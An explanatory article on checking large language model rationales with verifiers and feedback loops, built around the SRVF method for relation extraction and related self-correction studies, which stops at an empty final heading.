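# Verifying and correcting large language model reasoning through rationales and iterative feedback loops

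## How a model's stated reasons can be checked and sent back for revision

A large language model generates text by continuing a prompt, the text it receives as input. A user can ask it for both an answer and an explanation of that answer, called a rationale. A second program, the verifier, can then check the rationale as well as the answer. If the verifier rejects the rationale, the system can add information to the prompt and run the model again, repeating this until the verifier accepts the rationale or the system reaches a fixed limit on attempts. Researchers have built such loops for arithmetic, program code, mathematical proofs and extracting facts from text.

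The loop does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes such methods as "inference refinement". Only the prompt changes between attempts, and it can change the answer because of in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, showed that a model can take up a task from solved examples, called demonstrations, placed before the question, with no update to its parameters. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 typically had 10 to 100. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge that the model already acquired in training. Different demonstrations can therefore lead the same model to give a different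 answer.

### Eggs and a box

Relation extraction is the task of choosing, from a fixed list, the relation between two marked entities in a text. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Relation Extraction via Supervised Rationale Verification and Feedback*, illustrate its difficulty with two sentences about eggs and a box. The relation is Entity-Destination in "please move the eggs into the box" but Content-Container in "there are 5 eggs in the box".

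Both labels come from a benchmark of 10,717 sentences, built for a 2010 competition, which Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues describe in *SemEval-2010 Task 8* (2019). It has nine relations plus the label Other. Entity-Destination applies when an entity is moving towards a destination, and Content-Container when an object sits in a delimited space. Because the two overlap, Hendrickx and colleagues chose between them by whether the sentence describes a state or a movement. A sentence about apples already in a basket is labelled Content-Container, while one about someone putting apples there is labelled Entity-Destination. Using this rule, two human annotators agreed on 95.8% of the sentences collected for Content-Container and 75.2% of those for Entity-Destination.

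Language models confuse the labels Entity-Destination and Content-Container more often. Across all their SemEval runs, Li and colleagues counted 687 cases in which Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, labelled an Entity-Destination sentence as Content-Container. Their prompt contains an instruction, demonstrations, the ten labels, the sentence and its two entities. The model then fills in an explanation field and then a prediction field. Following the pattern of the demonstrations, the explanations quote a key phrase, state what it implies and assign each entity a role.

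A model might wrongly label the relation in the first sentence Content-Container, reasoning that the key phrase "eggs into the box" implies that the box holds the eggs, which makes the eggs the content and the box the container. This rationale is plausible, quotes the sentence accurately and supports the label, but it leaves out "move", the word that determines the correct relation.

This rationale gives a verifier evidence about the answer, but it is not a record of how the model produced the answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a written chain of reasoning can open parts of a process to inspection without reproducing that process faithfully. The model may have chosen Content-Container because eggs and boxes often appear together in its training data, and written the part about the key phrase to fit.

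### From verdict to second attempt

Li and colleagues write the first attempt as

{r, y} = f(D, x)

where x is the sentence with its two marked entities, D the set of demonstrations, f the language model, r the rationale and y the predicted label. The verifier examines r. If r passes, the system outputs y. If r fails, the system replaces D with a new set of demonstrations and runs f on the same x, which yields a new rationale and a new label for the verifier to examine. They allow five iterations.

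Feedback can take forms other than new demonstrations. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research mathematics, the verifier reads an assembled proof from beginning to end. If it rejects the proof, it writes a separate document locating every material defect, which guides the revision before the next check. *VeriMath* (2026) describes a generator of school mathematics questions in which one model can both write and check the questions, using different prompts and sampling settings for each task. A question must pass three checks in a row, and the system repairs a failing question at most three times before discarding it.

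Each retry gives an imperfect verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer, and the risk grows when the generator can adapt to earlier verdicts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that false acceptances can accumulate when a loop uses a verifier repeatedly, even if the verifier is reliable on isolated queries. Passing on the fifth attempt is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than passing on the first, unless the stopping rule accounts for the earlier attempts.

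### Four procedures that pass for correction

Claims that models "correct themselves" are based on at least four different procedures, and a reader cannot interpret an experiment's score without knowing which one it used.

Some methods choose among several answers without revising any of them. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common, while generate-and-rank scores them and takes the best. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exclude both from their definition of self-correction because neither refines a response, and treat them as baselines that correction methods should beat. Voting is a strong baseline. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A vote over nine responses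 scored 88.2%, and a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% with the same number of responses. But a vote only helps against errors that vary from sample to sample. If the model wrongly labels the eggs sentence Content-Container in four of five samples, the vote returns that label.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only the question and its own earlier output. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, is the best-known example. The same model writes an answer, then a critique of that answer, then a new answer with the critique in its prompt, and the cycle can repeat. The approach relies on errors being easier to recognise than to avoid. Intrinsic self-correction mostly failed on reasoning tasks with the models of 2023. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 review its answers to CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 75.8%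 to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 82.0% to 79.5%. They explain that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a request for review may push the model towards one of them.

That result still holds on some tasks but not on others. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on several kinds of task. On SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.64% to 93.59%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model's accuracy fell from 35.00% to 34.50%, because it corrected 12.75% of the answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. The second pass probably helped more on SAT because a model can check a solution by putting the values into the formula. Relation extraction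 is probably closer to the BBEH questions, since no substitution or calculation would show that Content-Container is the wrong label for an instruction to move eggs.

Revision with outside feedback gives a model information it did not produce from the question alone, such as an interpreter's error message, a search result or the verdict of a separately trained verifier. Kamoi and colleagues found that correction works well where such feedback is reliable, and that the bottleneck is generating it. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Models wrote formal proofs about programs and received diagnostics from a proof verifier and an automated solver, and the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7% over 1,000 evaluations. Models were best at fixing proofs that had the right form and conclusion but contained a step the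 verifier rejected, ending with an accepted proof in 125 of 159 such cases.

The remaining procedure uses the answer key, although it can look just like the others in a results table. Some early experiments compared each new answer with the correct label and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. This can raise accuracy even if the model never sees the label, because right answers are never retried and wrong ones get more chances. With ten relation labels, a system that tried a different label each time would reach a perfect score within ten attempts. Under this rule, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, where unaided review had halved it. They remark that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model, and Kamoi and colleagues reject such experiments as evidence about self-correction.

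### How relation extraction keeps score

In the k-shot setting, researchers supply k labelled examples per label. Li and colleagues use k = 5, 10, 20 and 50. SemEval has ten labels, so 5-shot means 50 labelled sentences, against a test set of 2,717. This differs from few-shot prompting because k sets the size of the labelled pool, and the prompt has room for only part of that pool. Each prompt holds ten demonstrations for SemEval and four for TACRED, a larger benchmark with 42 labels.

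The other convention is the micro-F1 score. With equal weight on both types of error, the formula that Harbecke, Chen and colleagues give in *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) counts the relations the system names correctly, FP (false positives) counts the relations it names that do not hold, and FN (false negatives) counts the relations in the text that it fails to name. "Other" in SemEval and "no relation" in TACRED are negative labels, so a correct "Other" does not count toward TP.

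For example, a test set might have ten sentences, six that state a relation and four that belong under Other. A system labels three of the six correctly, gives two the wrong relation (including the eggs sentence) and puts the last under Other. It labels three of the other four correctly and assigns a relation to the fourth. Its accuracy is 60%. For micro-F1, it has three true positives, three false positives (the two wrong relations and the invented one) and three false negatives (the two sentences with a wrong relation and the one it put under Other). The score is 6/12, or 50%. The mistake about the eggs counts twice, as a false positive for Content-Container and a false negative for Entity-Destination.

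| Label for the eggs sentence | TP | FP | FN | Micro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-Container (first attempt) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50.0% | 60% |
| Entity-Destination (repaired) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 66.7% | 70% |
| Other (rejected, no new attempt) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 54.5% | 60% |

*ANCHOR-RE* (2026), a system for biomedical texts, has a verifier that compares each predicted relation with rules drawn from past errors. If a rule applies, the verifier changes the label to "no relation" without having the language model try again. This fully corrects the error when the sentence states no relation. If the model has confused one relation with another, the change raises micro-F1 by a few points but leaves the answer wrong.

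Leaving the negative label out of micro-F1 keeps systems from scoring well by defaulting to "no relation". *KLUE* (2021), a Korean benchmark, excludes the label for this reason. Harbecke and colleagues report that 79.5% of TACRED's samples carry no relation, so a system that always answered "no relation" would have about 80% accuracy on such data but a micro-F1 of zero.

### Supervised rationale verification and feedback

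When Li and colleagues adapted Self-Refine to relation extraction, they prompted the model to look for inconsistency between the rationale and the predicted label, since calculation errors do not occur in this task. This check would give no reason to reject the faulty eggs rationale, which supports the same label the model predicted, Content-Container. Li and colleagues ran this version for a single round because further rounds made the results worse. They also object that the feedback in Self-Refine includes no new demonstrations, and they argue that the old ones would lead the model back to its first answer.

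Li and colleagues' own method, supervised rationale verification and feedback (SRVF), came out of Wuhan University in December 2024 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. Its verifier, the rationale supervisor, is a small encoder that starts from BERT, a 2018 language model, and turns each rationale into a vector. It is trained on rationales that the large model wrote for correct labels and for wrong ones. At test time, the supervisor compares a new rationale with stored examples of both kinds that share its predicted label. If the nearest match is a rationale for a wrong label, the supervisor rejects the answer and retrieves labelled sentences on which the model made similar mistakes. Those sentences, with their correct labels and sound rationales, become the demonstrations for the next attempt. SRVF is a form of revision on outside feedback because it draws on labelled training sentences,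 though never on the answer to the test sentence. It raised micro-F1 over plain in-context learning on all three of the paper's main benchmarks. It also addressed a problem that Kamoi and colleagues had described as unexplored a few months earlier, correction with a trained component when training data is scarce. In the smallest SemEval setting, all the rationales used to train the supervisor come from just 50 labelled sentences.

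## Biased, unbiased and flawed rationales, and how examples of each are collected

Researchers need examples of good and bad rationales to train a verifier. Relation-extraction benchmarks contain neither, because they label each sentence without explaining why the label is right. Li and colleagues had the language model write both kinds, using only the labelled sentences.

### Relation bias and its causal diagram

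The target error is relation bias, in which a model relies on knowledge from training and chooses a relation that the sentence does not support. For example, "data" and "study" are the marked entities in "data is derived from a study". The correct label is Entity-Origin because the data comes from the study. A model may instead answer Product-Producer, following the stereotype that data is a product someone makes. Investigators did make this data, but the sentence does not mention them.

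Li and colleagues model the process with a structural causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its nodes are the input X (the sentence and its two entities), the demonstrations I, the bias B, the rationale R and the label Y. The arrow directly from X to R represents a rationale based on the sentence. A longer path runs from X through B to R. On that path, the word "data" triggers an association with producers, and the rationale describes the study as a producer. Both paths lead to fluent text of the same form, so a reader cannot tell from the output which path produced it.

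Researchers who study causes handle this kind of problem by setting a value instead of observing it. In a drug trial, for example, a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so a patient's health no longer influences that choice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this step as do(Y = y), which means setting Y to y and removing every arrow into Y from the causal diagram. Li and colleagues approximate this by writing the chosen value into the prompt. It is only an approximation because the prompt still contains the sentence, which can trigger the same associations while the model writes.

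### Asking for a rationale when the label is known

Label-guided intervention, the paper's method for collecting good rationales, uses two prompts. The paper's example sentence begins "The fueltruck was contained in a large box" and adds that the box was there to hold any spilled diesel. The correct relation between truck and box is Content-Container.

The first prompt includes that label, an instruction to explain why the relation holds, and a solved demonstration, about a therapist and a kind of manual therapy, that sets the format. In its explanation, the model cites the phrase about the truck in the box, infers that the truck is the content being stored, and labels the truck "Content" and the box "Container". In the diagram's notation, this means applying do(Y = Content-Container) and then observing R.

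The second prompt checks the rationale. It contains the sentence, the two entities, the list of ten labels and the rationale the model has just written, but not the answer. This step intervenes on the rationale, do(R = r), and observes the answer, Y. In this example, the model answers Content-Container, the correct label, so Li and colleagues add the rationale to the unbiased set. They would have left it out if the model had given any other answer.

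An unbiased rationale is one that the model wrote when given the correct label and from which it could derive that label again. These rationales train the rationale supervisor and fill the explanation field of the demonstrations, so a mistake in one can affect both the verifier and the generator.

### Leading the model into a mistake

To collect bad rationales, Li and colleagues use the ordinary extraction prompt but take its demonstration from a sentence whose label differs from the correct label of the sentence under test. They call this diversified intervention and write it as an operation on the demonstrations, I.

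For the fuel truck example, the demonstration might be a sentence labelled Entity-Destination, with its own unbiased rationale. If the model follows that pattern, writes that "in a large box" implies the truck ended up there, and answers Entity-Destination, Li and colleagues keep the rationale with its wrong label. If the model answers Content-Container despite the demonstration, they discard that run. They repeat the procedure with randomly chosen demonstrations with various labels, so one sentence can yield several different mistakes. They want this variety because the supervisor has to distinguish between kinds of mistakes when it chooses feedback.

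A biased rationale in SRVF is thus any rationale that the model wrote to support a wrong label. Li and colleagues call the collected texts only "potentially" biased, with good reason, because the procedure changes the demonstration and nobody observes B. A model that answers Entity-Destination right after an Entity-Destination example may be copying the label rather than relying on a stereotype about trucks and boxes. This matters little for training a verifier if the induced mistakes resemble the ones the model makes at test time. The resemblance seems close enough to be useful, since replacing diversified intervention with random sampling lowered the final scores, though by less than removing label guidance did. Li and colleagues also tried five versions of each collection prompt and saw only small fluctuations in the results.

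### Errors made by rule, and errors found by alignment

Earlier work on reasoning tasks could draw on correct solutions written out step by step, which relation extraction lacks. A program can damage such solutions to produce flawed ones. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *ROSCOE* to build and test a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. They altered half of the reference steps using 12 perturbation rules, such as repeating a step, shuffling the numbers or swapping an arithmetic operation. They then used the damaged solutions as negative examples to train the encoder behind the scores.

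Rules can also generate feedback that identifies the error. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a critic, a model that writes feedback on another model's intermediate steps. For math word problems, their program changed a number or an operator in a correct equation, or deleted an operator. Because the program made the change, it could record the error's type and position, and a template turned that record into a sentence such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". They also prompted GPT-3.5 to write faulty steps from descriptions of the error types, but in their experiments they trained the critic on the rule-generated errors.

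In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) found that using perturbed steps as negative examples did not help their verifier. They describe such negatives as "easy", with artifacts unlike a language model's own mistakes. Instead, they sampled roughly 100,000 solutions with wrong final answers for each task and aligned each solution with the reference to find where it went wrong.

Suppose someone packs three boxes of 12 eggs and four eggs break. The reference solution is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 4 = 32. A rule that swaps operators would produce 36 + 4. A model that misreads the question might assume four broken eggs in every box and write 36 − 12 = 24, which is a more natural mistake. The alignment algorithm pairs the steps of the model's solution with those of the reference so that the total difference in meaning is as small as possible, leaving gaps for missing or extra steps. It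 then compares the numbers after the equals sign in each pair of arithmetic steps. The first steps both give 36, but the second steps give 24 and 32, so the model's second step becomes a negative example and the reference step its correct counterpart. The procedure stops at the first mismatch because every example must begin with a correct partial solution. Khalifa and colleagues measured the difference in meaning with the ROSCOE encoder, which was itself trained on perturbed solutions.

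Another study supports their complaint about rules. Golovneva and colleagues measured how well their scores tracked errors, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For the best score on each dataset, the association ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across six datasets with rule-made errors, and from 0.54 to 0.82 across five datasets where human judges had marked errors in model-written reasoning. The two groups contain different tasks, so the origin of the errors may explain only part of the gap.

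A later paper, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), controls for this better. Wu and colleagues inserted errors into correct solutions and trained small models to announce the mistake and then write the right step. They designed the errors to imitate real ones. For gemma-3 on four-digit multiplication, 99% of a sample of real errors appeared word for word among 10,000 injected ones. Even so, the trained model recognised 83% of injected errors but only 20% of those made by a version of gemma-3 trained on clean solutions. Wu and colleagues conclude that real errors depend on their context in a way that injected ones do not. They were training a model to correct itself, so the result bears only indirectly on separate verifiers, but it suggests that listing the right types of error is not enough.

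Rules are still used because they require few resources and give exact labels. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains step verifiers on 20,000 errors generated from symbolic logic templates, including confusing AND with OR and taking a step without its prerequisite.

Neither approach transfers easily to relation extraction. There are no reference rationales to damage, and a rationale usually has only one step, so there is nothing to align. Like GRACE, Li and colleagues collect mistakes the model itself makes, but they use the label instead of a reference solution. These mistakes are not entirely spontaneous, because the misleading demonstration helps to cause them.

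### Right answers with bad reasons

SRVF sorts rationales by label, so it has no category for a bad rationale that leads to the right answer. Diversified intervention discards such a rationale because the model answered correctly. Label-guided intervention may accept it as unbiased if the model can recover the label from it. The broader term "flawed rationale" covers any rationale that contains an error, whether or not the answer is right.

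Such rationales can be very common. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B answer questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. GPT-4 then judged whether each rationale was factually and logically sound, using supporting facts from the dataset. The answer was correct in 59% of the solutions, but only 19% of those correct solutions had a valid rationale. About 11% of all solutions therefore had both a correct answer and a valid rationale.

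One question is whether Supreme Court justices have longer terms than most senators. GPT-4 rejected a rationale that gave a justice's term as nine months, treated this as longer than a senator's six years, and concluded "yes". The correct answer is yes, but because justices serve for life.

The judge was told to prefer "False" if in doubt, and its agreement with the researchers' own verdicts on 100 rationales was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. This strictness does not explain the low share of valid rationales, however. Kawabata and Sugawara examined 100 rejected StrategyQA rationales by hand and found errors in all but three. If the same rate held among the correct answers, the valid share would rise from 19% to about 21%.

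The figure depends on the task and the model. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a weak model will get many right by luck. With ten relation labels, guesses are right less often, so the share of correct answers with valid rationales is probably higher than 19%.

This affects training because many verifiers learn from solutions labeled good whenever the final answer is right. Kawabata and Sugawara tested such verifiers on sets of five candidate solutions. In each set, one solution had a valid rationale and a correct answer, two had an invalid rationale and a correct answer, and two had an invalid rationale and a wrong answer, so picking at random would find the valid solution 20% of the time. When they gradually replaced ordinary correct-answer solutions in the training data with ones that GPT-4 had approved, the verifier found the valid solution more often, but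 its rate of picking a correct answer barely changed.

Their method for improving the training data without GPT-4, REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection), runs a knockout tournament between rationales. For each training question, the model generates solutions, and eight with the correct answer enter the tournament. The same model compares two rationales at a time and picks the one that is more factually grounded and logically consistent. It makes each comparison five times, alternating the order of the two rationales, and the one chosen most often advances. The final winner becomes the positive example for that question.

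| Dataset | Valid rationale picked, ordinary training | Valid rationale picked, REPS | Answer correct, ordinary training | Answer correct, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.90% | 53.05% | 52.40% | 54.75% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.02% | 40.90% | 45.80% | 46.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% | 67.10% | 67.25% |

REPS made verifiers clearly better at finding valid rationales but only slightly better at finding correct answers. Comparing rationales in pairs contributed to these gains. When the model scored each rationale on its own instead, the resulting verifiers did much worse on ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA and about the same on DROP.

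REPS selects a rationale by tournament, so it picks a winner even when every candidate is flawed. While building the GPT-4-approved training set, Kawabata and Sugawara found no valid solution for 285 of 1,603 StrategyQA questions after checking up to 20 attempts at each. For questions like those, the winning rationale is probably a bad one. In one rationale that REPS selected, a bee hummingbird weighs 0.4 grams and a pea weighs 0.2 grams, yet the conclusion is that the two could balance a scale. As the researchers increased the number of candidates and votes, the winning rationales grew longer and the verifiers became less accurate, apparently because the model's bias toward long answers built up over the rounds.

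### Miracle steps

Newer models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning in mathematics, where lucky answers would seem less likely. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained by rewarding only correct final answers. Four annotators checked its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the faults behind correct answers into six types, several of which can occur in a single solution.

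| Type | What goes wrong, although the answer is right | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing a few cases and declaring a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumping to the correct result with no valid derivation | 21 |
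| Unverified assumptions | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. A missing check that x is not zero is easy to add, but a miracle step can't be repaired because no argument leads to the answer. In one example of a miracle step, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73.

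Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was getting the answer from somewhere other than its derivation. To test this, they asked it for a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely replies. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its solutions had other faults. Memorised answers from the training data would explain the difference, but the researchers describe the link as a correlation and do not rule out other causes.

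They also gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems on which every correct answer from the Qwen model had relied on unsound reasoning. Human annotators found unsound solutions from every model, ranging from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because of how the researchers chose the problems, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that the fault was not confined to small models.

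Training can reduce miracle steps. Mang and colleagues had a second model score each whole solution against a list of criteria for that problem, and used this score as the reward instead of rewarding a correct answer. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

### Does deriving the label show that a rationale is sound?

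One objection to label-guided intervention is that the model writes a rationale to justify a label it has already been given, and would presumably have tried to justify a wrong label too. Deriving the label from the rationale afterwards shows that the rationale supports the label, but not that its statements are true. The rationale about the nine-month term would very likely pass this check, since anyone who accepts that nine months is longer than six years will answer "yes".

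The fuel-truck prompts show how lenient the check can be. The second prompt still contains the sentence, so the model could find the label without using the rationale. The rationale also names the roles "Content" and "Container", so the model could simply match them to Content-Container in the list of labels. A stricter check would remove the sentence and the role names, or test whether a rationale for a wrong label also leads the model back to that label.

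Arguably, SRVF does not need the model's real reasons, only examples of sound explanations for each label. This argument depends on the explanations being sound, which Li and colleagues had people assess.

GPT-4 scored each rationale for the 5-shot training sets from 1 to 5 and gave its reasons. There were 50 rationales from SemEval, 210 from TACRED and 200 from Re-TACRED, a corrected version of TACRED. A score of 3 means partly correct with errors, and 4 means mostly correct with very slight flaws. Three human experts then read each score and the reasons for it, and could raise or lower the score.

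| Model that wrote the rationales | SemEval | TACRED | Re-TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4.15 | 3.66 | 3.88 | 3.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.31 | 3.85 | 4.28 | 4.15 |

Most of the rationales were probably decent explanations, even from a small model. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores on TACRED to its many labelling errors, and the higher scores on the corrected version are consistent with this. Wrong benchmark labels harm both collections, because label-guided intervention asks the model to justify the wrong label, and diversified intervention can classify a sound rationale as biased for supporting the correct label.

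The averages count the three benchmarks equally despite their different sizes. Weighted by the number of rationales, they come to about 3.81 and 4.09. Some results were weaker than the averages show. Before the experts adjusted them, GPT-4's scores for Llama-2 on TACRED averaged 3.50. If those scores were whole numbers, as the criteria imply, at least one rationale in six scored 3 or lower. Yet the study has as many rationales as training sentences, which suggests that the derivation check removed few, if any.

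The experts started from GPT-4's score and explanation instead of scoring the rationales independently, so their 91.3% agreement with GPT-4 may partly reflect a reluctance to change an existing score. They also rated only unbiased rationales, so it is unclear how much the biased and unbiased collections differ in quality, apart from the labels they support.

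## Training a verifier by contrasting rationales

The rationale supervisor has to reject rationales for wrong labels and tell different mistakes apart, so that its feedback suits the mistake. Li and colleagues train one encoder for both tasks. They use contrastive training, which adjusts the encoder's parameters so that rationales of the same kind get similar vectors and rationales of different kinds get dissimilar ones.

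### From text to vector

BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, a list of 768 numbers in the base version. A token's vector depends on the rest of the text, so "box" gets different vectors in "into the box" and "in the box".

Comparing two rationales requires one vector for each. Some encoders use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, and others average the vectors of several tokens. Li and colleagues do not specify which method the supervisor uses. They measure similarity with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. For vectors of length one, it ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning greater similarity.

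Training runs for 50 passes over the data in batches of 128. The supervisor adds little to the running time. Li and colleagues told a reviewer that, with a seven-billion-parameter model, the whole loop, including retries, raised the average time per SemEval sentence from 0.31 to 0.40 seconds.

The encoder receives only the rationale, not the sentence, so it cannot detect what the rationale leaves out. In the eggs example, the faulty rationale omits "move", and the supervisor has to detect the mistake from the remaining text. The word "into" in the quoted phrase "eggs into the box" is still a clue, but a rationale containing only the claim that the box holds the eggs would have no such clue.

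### Four kinds of pair

Li and colleagues define a "bias situation" as a combination of a true label and the wrong label the model chose. For example, a model that labels "please move the eggs into the box" as Content-Container has mistaken Entity-Destination for Content-Container. With ten labels, there are 90 possible bias situations. The supervisor trains on four kinds of pair.

| Pair | Effect of training | Example |
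|---|---|---|
| Two unbiased rationales with the same label | Pulls them together | A truck in a box and apples in a basket, both correctly explained as Content-Container |
| Two biased rationales in the same situation | Pulls them together | Moving eggs into a box and putting apples into a basket, both wrongly explained as Content-Container |
| A biased and an unbiased rationale from one sentence | Pushes them apart | The eggs sentence explained as Content-Container and as Entity-Destination |
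| Two biased rationales in different situations | Pushes them apart | The eggs sentence explained as Content-Container, and "data is derived from a study" explained as Product-Producer |

A plain right-or-wrong classifier has no equivalent of the last row. It learns from one rationale at a time, labeled "right" or "wrong". The mistake about eggs and the mistake about data get the same label, which doesn't train the classifier to distinguish them. This is enough for judging whether a rationale is right, but not for choosing feedback.

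When the model answers Content-Container at test time, the supervisor has to distinguish a bad Content-Container rationale from good ones for other sentences. This comparison matters most at test time, but none of the four kinds of training pair includes it. A biased and an unbiased rationale from the same sentence always support different labels, so an encoder could separate them just by whether they mention a "Container" or a "Destination".

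Some of the pairs from different situations require more than this. Suppose the model labels the eggs sentence and a sentence about the pages of a book as Content-Container. The true labels differ (Entity-Destination and Component-Whole), so training pushes the two rationales apart even though both name a content and a container. The encoder has to rely on something else in the text. Experiments would have to show whether it learns enough from such pairs to tell good Content-Container rationales from bad ones. The missing comparison may help explain why contrastive training beat an ordinary classifier by less than half a point of micro-F1 on average.

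### The loss, worked through once

A loss is a number that training reduces by adjusting a model's parameters. For a set P of positive pairs (those to pull together) and a set N of negative pairs (those to push apart), the supervisor's loss is

L = −log { [ (1/|P|) Σ over P of exp(s/τ) ] / [ Σ over P and N of exp(s/τ) ] }

Here s is the similarity of the two rationales in a pair, |P| is the number of positive pairs, log is the natural logarithm, and τ is the temperature, a positive constant that the researchers choose. This temperature is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a language model's output is. The loss falls when positive pairs become more similar or negative pairs become less similar.

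Take two positive pairs with similarities 0.8 and 0.6, and two negative pairs with similarities 0.5 and 0.1.

| Pair | Similarity | exp(s/τ) at τ = 0.2 | exp(s/τ) at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 54.60 | 2.23 |
| Positive | 0.6 | 20.09 | 1.82 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 12.18 | 1.65 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.11 |

At temperature 0.2, the average over the positive pairs is 37.34 and the sum over all four pairs is 88.52. Their ratio is 0.422, which gives a loss of about 0.86. At temperature 1, the average is 2.02 and the sum is 6.80, which gives a loss of about 1.21.

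The temperature determines how much each pair influences training. At 0.2, the negative pair with similarity 0.5 carries 88% of the negative weight (12.18 out of 13.83), so training mostly pushes apart the pair that the encoder is closest to confusing. At temperature 1, that pair's share is only 60%. Li and colleagues included the temperature to concentrate training on difficult pairs. However, at 0.2 the positive pair that is already closer also gets 73% of the pull, although the other pair needs it more.

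The loss can never reach zero, because the formula averages the positive pairs in the numerator but sums them in the denominator. With the two positive pairs in the example, the ratio could not exceed one half even if the negative pairs contributed nothing, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. The two losses in the example are 0.17 and 0.52 above this lower bound. In general, the bound is the logarithm of the number of positive pairs, so losses from batches with different numbers of positive pairs are not directly comparable. The bound does not change the direction of training, since it is constant for a given set of pairs.

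The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, has no such floor. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) defines it as a loss that takes one text as the anchor and compares its similarity to a single positive partner with its similarities to the other texts in the batch. A supervised version allows several positive partners per anchor. The rationale supervisor's formula has no anchor and puts all the pairs into one fraction, so it compares a pair of rationales about eggs with pairs about data and studies as well as with pairs that share one of its members.

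### The score at test time

The supervisor compares a new rationale r with the stored rationales for the label the model has just predicted. Call the biased ones B and the unbiased ones U. The bias score is

p = (highest similarity between r and any member of B) − (highest similarity between r and any member of U)

If p is above zero, the supervisor rejects the rationale and its label.

Suppose the model labels the eggs sentence Content-Container. The similarities in this example are invented. Among the stored mistakes with that label, the rationale about putting apples into a basket has a similarity of 0.82 to the new rationale, and the one about the pages of a book has 0.41. Among the sound Content-Container rationales, the one about the fuel truck has 0.70 and the one about apples already in a basket has 0.64. The score is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, so the supervisor rejects the answer.

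On the next attempt, the model answers Entity-Destination, and the supervisor switches to the stored rationales for that label. If the nearest mistaken rationale has a similarity of 0.55 and the nearest sound one has 0.79, the score is −0.24, so the supervisor accepts the answer and the system outputs it.

Only the nearest neighbour on each side counts, so a single faulty stored rationale can determine the verdict. Unequal set sizes can also skew the comparison. In the 5-shot SemEval setting, U has at most five rationales for each label, one per labelled sentence, while B can have many more if the model often chose that label by mistake during collection. The highest of many similarities tends to exceed the highest of a few, so this imbalance could cause false alarms for the labels that the model overuses. That bias may be reasonable, since the model's answers with those labels are more often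 wrong, but the method does not calibrate it.

B can also be empty if the model never chose a particular label by mistake while the researchers were collecting biased rationales, which is more likely with TACRED's longer list of labels. The formula then takes the maximum of an empty set. Li and colleagues do not say what the supervisor does in this case. The natural convention would be to accept the answer, but then the supervisor could never reject that label, however poor the rationale.

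### When training goes wrong

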